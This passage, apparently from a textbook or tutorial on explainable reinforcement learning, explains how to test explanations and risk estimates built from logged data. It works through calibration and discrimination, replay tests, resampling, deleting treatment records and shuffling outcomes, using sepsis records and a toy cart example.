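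As well as calibration, the tester has to check how well the model separates patients who died from those who survived. About 9.6% of the septic patients in Fatemi and colleagues' records died. A model that gave every patient a risk of 9.6% would be well calibrated, but it wouldn't separate the two groups, and no feature could explain its estimates.

Held-out outcomes show the risk under the logging policy, so they can reveal only overestimates of the risk under the best action. Suppose a model estimates that a group's risk of death is at least 25% whatever doctors do. If only 10% of a large group die, the estimate is probably wrong. If 40% die, it could still be right, because better treatment might have saved some of them. When the explained policy differs from the logging policy, few recorded runs may show what would have happened under it.

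A better check is possible when recorded conditions can be replayed. In *CrystalBox*, Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska (2024) explain a video-streaming controller by predicting how each choice will affect picture quality, changes in quality and stalling. They test the predictions by replaying network recordings held out of training while the controller makes its own decisions. This test assumes that the controller's decisions don't affect network conditions. The same method wouldn't work with a patient's recorded blood pressure, because a different treatment would have changed it.

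Resampling tests whether an explanation depends on a few records. Bewley lists this kind of consistency among the standard criteria for readable models. The tester builds a new log of the same size by drawing episodes from the original at random with replacement, reruns the analysis on it, and repeats this many times. Suppose only one episode in the cart's log shows braking at (1, 1). About 37% of the resampled logs will lack that episode, and in those the weights at (3, 1) change from (−0.25, +0.25) to (−0.33, +0.17). The signs stay the same, but the two weights are no longer equal in size. If the original log has no braking at (1, 1), every resampled log will lack it too, so the explanation will look stable even though it is wrong.

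For a transition graph, the tester should also vary the merging radius and the search depth. A weight that changes sign after a small change in radius probably reflects how the states happened to merge. Agreement across settings supports a weight less strongly than a sign change counts against it. This table gives the least-squares weights for the cart with the dashboard light, again at (3, 1) with a full log.

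| Search depth | Distance | Speed | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 3 or more | −0.2 | +0.15 | +0.4 |

The light has the largest weight at every depth. All the searches use the same log, in which the light comes on exactly when the speed is 2, so the same error affects all of them.

A tester can also create a gap in the data by deleting every record of a common treatment in one group of patients. The tester can then compare the model's estimate for that treatment with the deleted outcomes, and check whether the feature weights change or any warning appears. Repeating this for several treatments shows how large the errors from such gaps tend to be. Real gaps may cause larger errors, because doctors usually have a reason for never trying a treatment.

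In the dashboard light example, deleting all braking at (1, 1) changes the weights for distance, speed and light at depth 2 from (−0.25, 0, +0.5) to (−0.33, +0.17, 0), so the light loses all its weight. This shows that the original explanation depended on a single kind of move, but it doesn't show that the light is harmless.

A tester can also shuffle the outcomes as a control. Pereira and colleagues mention randomising a model's labels as a common sanity check, and for a hospital log this would mean randomly reassigning deaths and recoveries among the patients. If the risk curves still rise convincingly before each reassigned death, they reflect how the method spreads outcomes backwards. This could plausibly happen in a graph as sparsely merged as Davoodi and Komeili's hospital graph.

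A log alone is therefore enough to test the accuracy of risk estimates for the logging policy fairly well, and to test the fidelity of an explanation to its model. It isn't enough to test effect, because no check on the log can rule out confounding. Testing usefulness also takes more than the log, although logged cases can be used in a study like the one with the 86 doctors, at no risk to patients. To score the doctors' decisions, the researchers would still need to know the best treatment for each case, which the log doesn't record.
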